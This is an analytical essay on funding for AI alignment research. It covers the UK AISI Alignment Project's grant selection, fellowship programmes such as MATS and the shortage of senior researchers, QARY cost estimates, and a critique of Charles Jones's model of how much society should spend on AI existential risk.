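AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. That was a large sum for alignment research in the narrow sense. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, converts it to about $20 million and estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. But the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British agency in the coalition, already had its own £59 million project on safeguards for AI.

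In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and others joined, adding £12 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. This brought the total to £27 million. Two of the backers, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, are also listed in Manifund's table of philanthropic funders, so adding the £27 million to that table's total would count some money twice.

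The fund offers academics and non-profits between £50,000 and £1 million per project, and may consider larger amounts. They can also get computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers. Companies may instead receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. Most projects should last between 6 and 24 months, although AISI recommends 4 to 6 months for those it pays for directly.

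### From 800 applications to 60 projects

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage selection process. Researchers first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. AISI judged these on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver, and a proposal had to pass on all five. Each shortlisted team then had three or four weeks to write a full application with the help of an AISI researcher. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria.

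AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The 60 projects come from eight countries.

The first stage removed about 87% of the applications, while 59% of the shortlisted ones received funding. Most of the selection therefore depended on about 1,200 words per application. AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, although some applications will have arrived earlier. A quick reading can remove proposals that are off topic or clearly unworkable, but it is less reliable for choosing between two reasonable ones.

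### Was the £27 million awarded?

Official statements differ on whether AISI awarded the £27 million or only had it available. In February, AISI called it the total "available for alignment research". The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, was worded similarly and mentioned a second round due that summer. Some of the money could therefore have been for later grants. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

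The later statement is probably right. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its contribution would increase the number of projects funded "in the current round", which is consistent with the fund having spent the new money straight away. AISI's announcements don't separate cash grants from computing credits and venture investments, so the £27 million may not all be cash. Researchers also haven't received all of it yet. AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears, so a two-year project that started in spring 2026 would receive its last payment in 2028.

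### How much more the fund could have spent

If the 60 projects share £27 million, they receive an average of £450,000 each. This average can be used as a rough cost per project to estimate how many projects other budgets would fund.

| Projects | Number | Cost at £0.45 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the original £15 million | 33 | £15 million |
| Added by the extra £12 million | 27 | £12 million |
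| Shortlisted but refused | 41 | £18 million |
| All applications | 800 | £360 million |

The £18 million estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. In November 2025, Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that about 100 applications were "very promising" and that the fund was £13–17 million short. Adding that shortfall to the original £15 million puts the cost of all 100 at £28–32 million, or about £0.3 million each. At that price, the 41 refused proposals would have cost about £12 million.

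The figures don't quite fit together. If all 100 needed £28–32 million and 60 of them received £27 million, only another £1–5 million would have funded the other 41. At the low end, that is less than £25,000 each, under half the fund's minimum grant. Perhaps budgets grew when applicants worked out their full costs, or the £27 million includes computing credits, or the funders preferred larger projects.

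The extra £12 million is the best evidence of how much more money alignment research could use well. AISI had already reviewed the applications when the new funders joined, so it could raise its spending by 80% without seeking new proposals. OpenAI describes the additional projects as "already-vetted" and high in quality. Irving was looking for donors and OpenAI was announcing a donation, so both had reasons to praise the projects. But if they were even roughly right, the fund could have spent perhaps £40 million on this round before quality fell sharply.

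That doesn't mean it could spend £40 million every year. A first call for proposals attracts ideas that researchers have been collecting for years, and a second call soon afterwards would attract fewer. The £360 million doesn't measure demand either, because nobody outside AISI knows how much the 800 applicants asked for, and AISI rejected about 700 of the proposals.

A funder can also commit a lot of money to alignment within months by giving it to a single organisation, but that organisation may take years to find good uses for it. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, which Irving now leads, is worth about £120 million, over four times the whole Alignment Project. Resolution had nearly 30 staff in August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Some of them already worked in the field, because Resolution had merged with another group, Timaeus. At $500,000 a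 year for each employee, close to Redwood's costs, 30 people would take more than ten years to spend the grant. To spend it in three years, Resolution would need about 107 staff, or fewer if it buys a lot of computing, as it intends.

### Why oversubscription proves little

The 740 refusals don't show that a lot of good alignment research went unfunded, because applying took little work. An expression of interest was only 1,200 words long. With a 7.5% chance of an average grant of £450,000, it was worth about £34,000 to the applicant, so almost anyone with a related idea had reason to write one.

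AISI's guidance also encouraged researchers to apply if they were unsure whether their work was in scope. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allowed one person to submit several distinct proposals, and suggested that applicants rejected by two earlier AISI schemes apply to this one. The 800 applications therefore don't represent 800 separate teams waiting to work on alignment.

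Changing research subject is difficult, so some applicants will have relabelled existing work, but AISI has not published an estimate of how many. One of the funded projects shows how hard this is to judge. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that Silverstein had already developed with a colleague. They will examine whether its predictable behaviour makes it easier to steer a model towards aligned solutions, and whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. Another funder might well have paid for the work on training and performance as ordinary machine-learning research, but the work on steering might never have happened without this grant.

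Outsiders also can't judge the quality of the refused proposals, because AISI has not published its marks and gave refused applicants no individual feedback. AISI shortlisted about 12.5% of proposals, which is consistent with very different pools. If about two thirds of proposals would pass on any one criterion, and passing on one were independent of passing on the others, then $0.66^5$, or 12.5%, would pass on all five. Many of the rejected proposals would then have failed on just one point, such as an unrealistic budget, which the applicants could have corrected. But the same share could come from a pool in which one proposal in eight was excellent and the rest were hopeless.

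Jacob and Lefgren's study of NIH applicants suggests that even a good project may not need the grant. For its smaller Challenge Fund, AISI explicitly asks for research that would not otherwise occur (*Grants*). The Alignment Project's five criteria don't include this, though applicants had to justify their need for the money in the budget section and declare any other funding. If a third of the 60 projects would have gone ahead anyway, the fund paid £27 million for 40 additional projects, or £0.68 million each instead of £0.45 million.

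An earlier AISI scheme, the Systemic Safety grants, was about as oversubscribed but funded research on a different subject, protecting hospitals, financial markets and other parts of society from AI-related failures. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists projects on disinformation during emergencies, privacy and wearable devices, and AI in judicial decisions.

| | Systemic Safety grants | Alignment Project |
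|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 300 | over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (27%) | 101 (13%) |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Funded, as a share of the shortlist | 24% | 59% |
| Funded, as a share of applications | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Usual maximum grant | £200,000 | £1 million |

The two schemes also selected proposals differently. For the Systemic Safety grants, more than 150 external reviewers drew up the shortlist, an expert panel assessed it, and AISI made the final choice. Yet the two success rates are within one percentage point of each other. A rate of about 7% may reflect the number of academics seeking money and the small budgets more than any special shortage of alignment funding. Some proposals may appear in both columns, since AISI invited rejected applicants to apply again.

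### Whether the fund enlarged the field

Many of the grantees in the first round work in mathematics, learning theory, economics or cognitive science. If they had not studied alignment before, the fund has made the field larger instead of moving people from one safety team to another.

AISI intended this. Its guidance invited researchers who might never have considered the subject, and *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* concentrates on areas that its authors think the AI safety community underrates. Two of the grantees, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are prominent economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They and their colleagues will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They will also study how designers can influence a system's behaviour by making it forget some of what it has learned, which they could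 not do with a person. Neither economist would have been likely to take a job at an alignment organisation.

The labour such people add depends on how much of their time they give. If each of the 60 projects brought in two newcomers for a quarter of their time, the field would gain 30 FTEs, about 5% of the technical staff in McAleese's table, for as long as the grants last. Grants can also pay for postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, who may give much more of their time. But the fund is better suited to redirecting established scientists than to producing new ones, because its grants don't cover a full four-year doctorate or the cost of training. AISI also warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of relevant research.

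AISI has published the grantees' names, so anyone could look up their earlier papers and count how many had worked on alignment before. This would take a few days and would test the favourable reading directly. A second count two years after the grants end would show how many of the newcomers had stayed, since an economist might write one paper on alignment and then go back to studying auctions.

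### The second round

In February 2026, AISI announced that applications for the next round would open that summer, and in March it still expected them to. By 13 August, its website said instead that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant schemes. AISI gave no reason, and it doesn't appear to have announced another call for alignment research since.

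The coalition may not have found enough money for another round, or AISI may prefer to see results from the first. Irving left for Resolution between November and August, but nothing published connects his move with the decision. AISI may also have been short of staff time. If its researchers spent three days helping each of the 101 shortlisted teams, that took 303 working days, well over a year for one person. AISI also planned monthly calls with grantees, which would take another 360 days a year for 60 projects at half a day per call.

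The delay makes some of the first round's work less valuable. AISI told refused applicants that they could revise their proposals and submit them to a later round, but the 41 refused teams that had already improved theirs with AISI's help now have no such round to enter. The field could also lose people it has just paid to recruit. For example, a mathematician whose one-year grant ends in spring 2027 may return to her old subject if she can't count on more money.

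### What a test at the cutoff would need

For outsiders to compare applicants on either side of the funding line, AISI would need to release these records, without names if necessary:

- every application's marks on the five criteria, and the pass marks
- the panel's marks for the 101 full applications, and any separate scores from other funders
- how much each applicant asked for and received, and who paid
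- the order in which the coalition funded projects, including those it added when new money arrived
- the later research and other funding of all applicants, including those it refused.

Some of this would be easy to collect. The application form asked for links to applicants' research profiles and for up to five earlier publications or other outputs, so AISI already has a baseline to compare their later work with.

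In the first stage, a proposal had to pass on every criterion, so a high average mark could not make up for one failure. An analysis of this stage would therefore need to use each proposal's lowest mark relative to the pass mark. It would measure the effect of being shortlisted, which brought several weeks of expert help as well as a 59% chance of a grant.

At the second stage, the 60 winners and 41 losers had all received that help, which makes them easier to compare. But different funders may have used different cutoffs, and 101 projects is a small sample. If researchers' output varies by five papers, as in the earlier example, a simple comparison of the two groups would reliably detect only differences of about three papers or more per researcher. A comparison limited to projects near the cutoff could detect only even larger differences.

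The extra £12 million allows another test, which doesn't involve refused applicants. AISI requires a final report from every grantee. If the coalition funded projects roughly in order of merit, independent experts could rate the reports without knowing that order, then compare the 33 or so projects that the original budget would have covered with the 27 or so that the new money added. Similar ratings for both groups would suggest that the fund had not yet reached the point where quality drops. With so few projects, the experts could detect only a large difference, but that is what a ministry would most need to know about before nearly doubling a budget.

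## Training programmes and the shortage of senior researchers

The Alignment Project's grants suit established scientists, but most new researchers come into AI safety through fellowships, training programmes in which a junior researcher spends a few months on a project under an experienced mentor. A spring 2026 survey of writing on hiring in the field forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year. It also reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that the field has too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors it trains. If that is right, a ministry that pays for more junior posts may get few extra researchers for its money.

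The best-known programme is MATS, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* describes as the world's largest source of AI safety researchers. It has offices in Berkeley and London, and its winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks. MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month and provides up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical work, for a total of up to about $67,000, excluding housing, meals, travel and staff. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get another 6 to 12 months, so a fellow may spend over a year in training.

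### Two thousand fellows in a field of 1,100

McAleese counted about 1,100 FTEs in AI safety in 2025, so the field seems to train twice its own number every year. This is partly because fellowships are short. Twelve weeks of full-time work is about a quarter of an FTE, and 12 weeks at ten hours a week is a sixteenth. If half of 2,250 fellows worked full-time and the other half worked ten hours a week, they would add up to about 350 FTEs.

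Nobody has published a breakdown of the 2,000 to 2,500, but many of them are probably in large part-time programmes. MATS now runs three cohorts a year of about 120 fellows each, or about 360 a year. To reach the total, the remaining 20 or so programmes would have to average 80 to 110 fellows a year each, and some are much smaller. Pivotal, for example, has had 129 alumni in seven cohorts.

In an analysis of 647 people from nine programmes, 12% had already completed another fellowship. At that rate, 2,250 fellows would include about 1,970 first-time fellows.

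If 10% of the field's researchers leave each year and it still grows by 20–30%, it needs new entrants equal to 30–40% of its size each year. We can compare this intake with the number of newcomers. The larger field sizes below come from the counts of conference papers, plus 500 non-technical staff.

| Size of the field (FTEs) | Entrants needed per year | Share of 1,970 new fellows |
|---|---|---|
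| 1,100 | 330–440 | 17–22% |
| 1,850 | 555–740 | 28–38% |
| 3,800 | 1,140–1,520 | 58–77% |

Even the largest field would not have room for 80% of the new fellows if nobody entered in any other way. The two numbers can both be right only if many fellows don't go straight into full-time safety work. Some will still be students, some will do another fellowship, and others will return to their old jobs.

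### How many fellows stay

In May 2026 MATS stated that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By August it was claiming 75% for those who graduated before 2026. If, say, 300 people had finished before 2025 and 200 during it, and the older group's rate were still 80%, the rate among the 200 would be about 68%. Recent graduates may need more time to find a job, or some older alumni may have left the field since the first figure.

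MATS has not explained how it arrived at either percentage, but its 2024 survey gives some idea of what such a figure can include. Of the 72 alumni who replied, 78% worked on alignment, including 49% who had a job or internship in it and 29% who were doing independent research. That research could mean anything from a well-funded project to unpaid work between jobs. Only 46% of the alumni surveyed replied. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to be working on alignment, the true share was about 57%.

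A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. According to an unsigned analysis on a website about selection at MATS, successful alumni were more likely to respond. The analysis also lists 94% of one cohort's respondents as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap almost completely or someone miscoded the answers.

Other programmes probably retain fewer people than MATS, which is prestigious and has mentors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who can recommend or hire their fellows. The analysis of 647 alumni also found that about 80% stayed in the field, but that part was done quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of AI safety work. Of 342 people who took an AI safety course in 2022, 18 worked on the subject roughly full-time before the course and 123 did later.

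A high retention rate doesn't show how many people MATS added to the field, since the strongest applicants might have found safety jobs anyway. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, says it aims to speed up careers more than to convert people from other subjects. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but if a stronger CV wins someone a job that another qualified person would have taken, the field gains only the difference between the work the two would have done.

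MATS could test this without a lottery by comparing applicants who got offers with those on its waiting list. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another unsigned page, the summer 2026 cohort had 2,203 applicants. Mentors ranked 189 as people they would consider, and 126 of these got offers while 63 went on the waiting list. Following both groups for two years would reliably detect a difference in retention of about 20 percentage points, or 12 points with three similar cohorts. Because mentors preferred the 126, the comparison would be biased in the programme's favour, so a small difference would suggest that MATS has little effect on retention.

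### The limit on supervision

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They told him that a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore hire people who need hardly any supervision, and rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Some said that a three-month fellowship is too short to tell who can work independently.

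BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same from talks with more than ten hiring managers, who mainly lacked people able to lead work on their own. Both organisations have an interest in promoting training, since MATS asks for donations and BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own free course. But they mostly train juniors, so a shortage of junior people would suit them better, which makes their finding of a senior shortage more believable.

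A simple model illustrates how this limit affects what a budget can buy. Suppose a field has 400 juniors and 200 senior researchers, each of whom can guide two juniors. Every year, 5% of the existing seniors leave and a quarter of the juniors finish their training. Half of those who finish become seniors and the other half leave. Each person costs £200,000 a year, so the field costs £120 million a year. Funders then double its budget to £240 million.

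| Year | Seniors | Juniors | Cost at £200,000 each | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | £120 million | £120 million |
| 2 | 240 | 480 | £144 million | £96 million |
| 3 | 288 | 576 | £173 million | £67 million |
| 4 | 346 | 691 | £207 million | £33 million |
| 5 | 415 | 829 | £249 million | none |

In the first year, news of the money attracts more applicants, but the number of supervised places stays the same. Employers can use the extra £120 million to compete for the same 200 senior researchers, which raises pay, as happened when American research budgets grew. They can also buy computing or leave the money in the bank. Over the first four years, £316 million of the £960 million goes to uses like these rather than to hiring more researchers at the old cost per head. The field could not spend the whole budget on hiring at that cost until the fifth year.

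If $m$ is the number of juniors each senior can guide, $g$ the share of juniors who become seniors, $T$ the years of training and $d$ the share of seniors who leave each year, the fastest the field can grow is

$$\text{growth per year}=\frac{m\,g}{T}-d$$

With the numbers above, this is $2\times0.5/4-0.05$, or 20%. Money speeds up growth only by changing one of the four terms in the formula or by bringing in seniors from outside.

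| Change to the example | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.8 |
| Each senior guides three juniors | 33% | 2.5 |
| Training takes three years | 28% | 2.8 |
| Three quarters of juniors become seniors | 33% | 2.5 |
| 10% of seniors leave each year | 15% | 5.0 |

Nobody has measured these quantities for alignment research. Each MATS cohort pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, or just over one fellow per mentor, but the mentors are volunteers with other jobs and could presumably guide more fellows if they were paid for their time. Teichman also found that some large organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits, so supervision isn't the constraint everywhere.

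Established scientists from other subjects avoid part of the delay. In the example, a scientist who can already supervise adds herself and two juniors to the field almost immediately. But she has to learn enough about alignment to guide them well, which may take a year or two.

Teichman's interviewees expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, because AI agents will do it. They also said that experienced engineers use these tools much better than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. Automation could therefore worsen the shortage of senior researchers and leave fewer junior posts in which to train new ones.

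### Research managers, grantmakers and operations leaders

Research managers help several researchers plan and finish their projects. They don't have to be outstanding researchers, and they can take over some of the supervision. If 50 managers allowed the 200 seniors in the example to guide three juniors each, the field could take on another 200 juniors. The managers would cost £10 million a year and the juniors £40 million. Without the managers, the same £50 million would pay for 250 juniors, but nobody would have time to supervise them. However, good research managers are also scarce, according to the spring survey.

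Grantmakers are even scarcer. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. Dividing Manifund's $566 million for 2025 among them gives $9–19 million each, and the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 gives $31–62 million. A single very large grant can raise the average without adding much work, so the workload has probably not tripled. Even so, small or unusual proposals would plausibly wait a long time for an assessment.

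Funders have been hiring. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. Some people think grantmakers need years of experience in the field to spot a weak proposal. Funders reply that an experienced researcher is usually more useful doing research, and that a capable junior can learn the job. Both may be right, but hiring juniors means that people with little research experience decide which research projects to fund.

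The shortage of operations leaders, who run hiring, finance and programmes, gets less attention. About seven programmes train people for non-research work, with around 300 participants this year. The people starting a new one, who have an interest in showing that it is needed, say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies, they say, may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the basic requirements. An organisation without anyone to run its hiring will find it hard to spend a large grant.

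*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by someone who has founded such an organisation, argues that too few talented people start or run organisations because researchers get more recognition. One objection is that the constraint is good research ideas, in which case more founders would just create more weak organisations. The essay replies that plenty of research areas, including control and interpretability, could use more people. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the tenth team in each area would achieve as much as the first.

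### Pricing programmes by the research they cause

A funder with several training programmes to choose from needs a common measure of what they produce. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety proposed the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of standard ability on robustness to hostile inputs, valued as if it happened now. The method has four steps:

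1. Estimate how many years of research the participants will do with the programme and without it, and take the difference.
2. Multiply by weights for the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their topic.
3. Reduce the value of later research by 20% for each year of delay.
4. Divide the total by the programme's cost.

For example, suppose a $200,000 course raises the chance that each of its 20 students becomes a researcher by ten percentage points. On average, it adds two researchers. If both start in four years, work for five years and have weights of one, they do ten years of research, which the discount reduces to 2.8 QARYs. The course therefore produces 14 QARYs per million dollars.

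The published results range much more widely than that.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a student programme | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

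The last row implies that a one-evening event produced research at a cost of about $35 per year of research. This is possible if hundreds of established researchers attended and a few changed their subject for years, but the estimate depends entirely on a guess about what they would have done otherwise. The combined 510 QARYs from the workshop and the social event exceed McAleese's estimate of the number of people working on AI safety in 2022.

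The relevance weight matters just as much. The Center also modelled an imaginary competition like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with $15,000 less in prize money and a more relevant topic, discouraging AI systems from seeking power. Its estimated benefit was 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the Trojan Detection Challenge. Nearly all of that 19-fold increase must come from judgements about the topic, because the imaginary competition is smaller.

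The discount rate mostly affects the choice between students and professionals. At 20% a year, one year of research today is worth six in eight years' time, about when some undergraduates would finish a doctorate. The Center chose this rate because early researchers can shape a young field. Someone who thinks research will become more useful as AI systems improve could instead increase its value by 20% for each year of delay. A year of research today would then be worth 0.23 of a year in eight years' time. Switching from the first view to the second makes the student's future work about 26 times as valuable relative to research today.

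The method also gives no value to advocacy, policy or operations, and the Center acknowledges that it ignores interactions between programmes. Competition for supervisors is one such interaction. If two programmes each train 100 people who want to do research, but the field has only 100 supervised places, the method could count twice as much research as the programmes produce. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a funder should train more juniors or pay somebody to supervise them.

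### Qualified applicants and unfilled posts

Some employers turn qualified applicants away, so people are not the only thing in short supply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with seven employers and recruiters and 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. Another routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to go further, yet interviewees described posts that stayed open for months. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated applicants.

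Training programmes turn good people away too. Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* describes a three-day workshop for experienced professionals that received over 700 applications and had no room for some of the best candidates. MATS regularly accepts people who have applied many times before. These applicants either improved in the meantime or were already good enough when MATS rejected them.

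Low acceptance rates are weaker evidence, because the same people apply to many programmes. At a rate of 3%, 2,250 places imply 75,000 applications. If everyone applied to eight programmes, there would be only about 9,400 applicants, and roughly a quarter of them would get a place. Applying would still take them a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that one applicant needed 22 hours for the MATS application alone.

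Some applicants are also weaker than their applications suggest. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, and recruiters complained about people using AI to tailor applications to the job description. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which a lack of money can't explain.

Employers' caution explains some of the unfilled posts. Several interviewees said that organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, and one went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Suppose an empty post costs £20,000 a month in lost work, and the best candidate so far has an 80% chance of doing well. Searching for another six months would cost £120,000 and might raise that chance to 90%. The delay is worthwhile only if a bad hire would cost more than £1.2 million. That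 is possible where a bad hire could take up most of a scarce supervisor's time, but it seems unlikely for most jobs with a trial period.

Whether talent or money is scarcer therefore depends on the job. There are more capable juniors than supervised places for them, but too few experienced people who can lead research, even when there is money to pay them. The Alignment Project could use an extra £12 million within months partly because many of its grants went to scientists who could already lead their own work. A ministry that funds organisations rather than individual scientists could ask each one how many qualified people it turned away last year, and whether it lacked money for salaries, supervisors or confidence in its ability to pick the right candidates.

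## Charles Jones's estimate of how much society should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, started from how much lower risk is worth to the people who would pay for it. Asking organisations what they lack can show how much money they could use, but not this value. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he concludes that the United States could probably justify spending at least 1% of its GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if only the benefits to people alive today are counted.

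Jones starts from the value that American agencies place on a statistical life, which is about $10 million. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

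### Consuming now or lowering the risk

In Jones's model, a typical person has a fixed income for a period of, say, ten years. They can consume it or spend part of it on lowering a one-time risk of extinction at the end of the period. If humanity survives, they consume all their later income. The best split is the one where the last dollar does equal good either way:

$$u'(c)=-\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

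The left side is the benefit of consuming one more dollar. On the right, $-\delta'(x)$ is how far another dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, $V$ is the value of life after the period, and $\beta$ discounts it because it comes later. Multiplying both sides by $x$ and dividing by $u'(c)\,c$ gives the paper's key condition:

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times L$$

Here $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. The elasticity $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk, and $L$ is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If consumption is $56,000 a year, a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

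Jones then guesses that $\eta$ is at least 0.01 and takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk:

$$0.01\times1\%\times180=1.8\%$$

In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal". In slides from July, he reached 1.8% again, but with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. Using the lower of the two versions' guesses for each input would have given 0.18%, and using the higher would have given 18%, so the agreement between the versions is no evidence for 1.8%.

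### The full model and its results

The rough calculation treats the elasticity as fixed, although it depends on how much people have already spent. For the full model, Jones chose a formula for the risk, which can be written as

$$\delta=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

The risk is $\delta_0$ if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most a share $\varphi$ of it, and each year's worth of GDP spent removes a fraction $\xi$ of the avoidable risk that remains. Spending a share $s$ of GDP for $T$ years adds up to $sT$ years' worth of GDP.

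Jones's baseline assumptions are that the risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, and the danger comes after ten years. Under these assumptions, he finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
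|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the highest possible risk was 10% instead, the average rose to 20.7%.

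The best amount is zero when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones puts the value of removing all the avoidable risk at about 60% of a year's GDP, and his approximate test for spending nothing is whether

$$\xi\times T\times0.6<1$$

At baseline, the left side is 3. Dividing the risk, the avoidable share or the effectiveness of spending by five lowers it to 0.6, and the best budget falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

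### The assumed effectiveness

All these results depend on $\xi$, the fraction of avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove. Jones sets it at 50% without citing evidence. If it is 20%, the best amount to spend falls to 7.2% of GDP, because safety is expensive and people buy less of it. If it is 80%, the best amount also falls, to 12.5%, because people can remove most of the avoidable risk for less. A small recommended budget could therefore mean either that safety spending hardly works or that it works very well.

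The baseline also fails a simple check, because on its assumptions the best amount to spend should be zero, not 15.8% of GDP. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes the baseline as spending a year's GDP to lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That costs $85,000 a person and lowers each person's chance of death by 0.25 percentage points, which comes to $34 million for each life saved. Even for the first dollars spent, which are the most effective under his formula, the cost is about $25 million per life. Both figures are well above $10 million, the value of a life in the model.

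The mistake seems to be in the units. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, and the formula for the risk uses that total. But when the model weighs the cost against the value of life, it counts only one year of lost consumption instead of ten. This is why the model can imply that society should spend 1.58 years' GDP to remove two thirds of the avoidable risk, when removing all of it is worth only 0.6 years' GDP. Jones does spread the cost over time in his introduction, where he converts the $100,000 into 5–10% of income a year for 10 to 20 years.

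With a ten-year period, counting the full cost has the same effect on the best amount to spend as dividing the risk by ten. A 5% risk then justifies the 8.3% of GDP that Jones reports for a 0.5% risk, and a 10% risk justifies the 15.8% he reports for a 1% risk. The next table applies this correction for several values of $\xi$.

| Avoidable risk removed by a year's GDP | Jones's model, 1% risk | Full cost counted, 1% risk | Full cost counted, 5% risk |
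|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0 | 8.3% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| 99% | 6.9% | 2.1% | 5.5% |

By a rough calculation, the best amount to spend would be zero in about four fifths of Jones's simulations instead of a third. So the paper's claim that most cases justify spending at least 1% of GDP doesn't hold for the range of risks he simulated, although it may hold for larger risks. The abstract of the final version, a book chapter, still makes the claim.

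The correction also applies to the 1.8%, which is a share of one year's income. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion.

### What studies of returns would have to supply

The elasticity in Jones's key condition covers all three steps from money to lower risk, and nobody has measured it. The grant studies come from other fields, medicine and energy, and measure effects only as far as publications, patents and company revenue. Jones himself ends his July slides by asking what evidence exists on how effective such spending is.

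If the elasticity is 0.01, the lower of Jones's two guesses, doubling all spending removes about 0.7% of the risk. If it is 0.1, his higher guess, doubling removes about 7%. The calculator that values each doubling of safety staff assumes the second figure.

The full model's formula behaves very differently from a constant elasticity when budgets are small. Suppose philanthropists doubled the $566 million they committed in 2025 and kept up the increase for ten years, costing an extra $5.7 billion. Suppose also that the initial risk is 1% and that 340 million Americans would benefit.

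| Assumption | Fall in risk | American lives saved (expected) | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline formula | 0.6 in a million | about 215 | $26 million |
| Each doubling removes 0.7% of the risk | 70 in a million | about 24,000 | $240,000 |

Spending that is a waste under the first assumption is an excellent buy under the second. Logarithmic returns make the first few billion dollars much more effective than later spending, whereas Jones's formula makes early spending only slightly more effective until the total reaches a large share of a year's GDP. Jones chose the formula to study very large budgets, and it is a poor guide to whether a ministry should spend its next £10 million.

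### Compared with the size of the field

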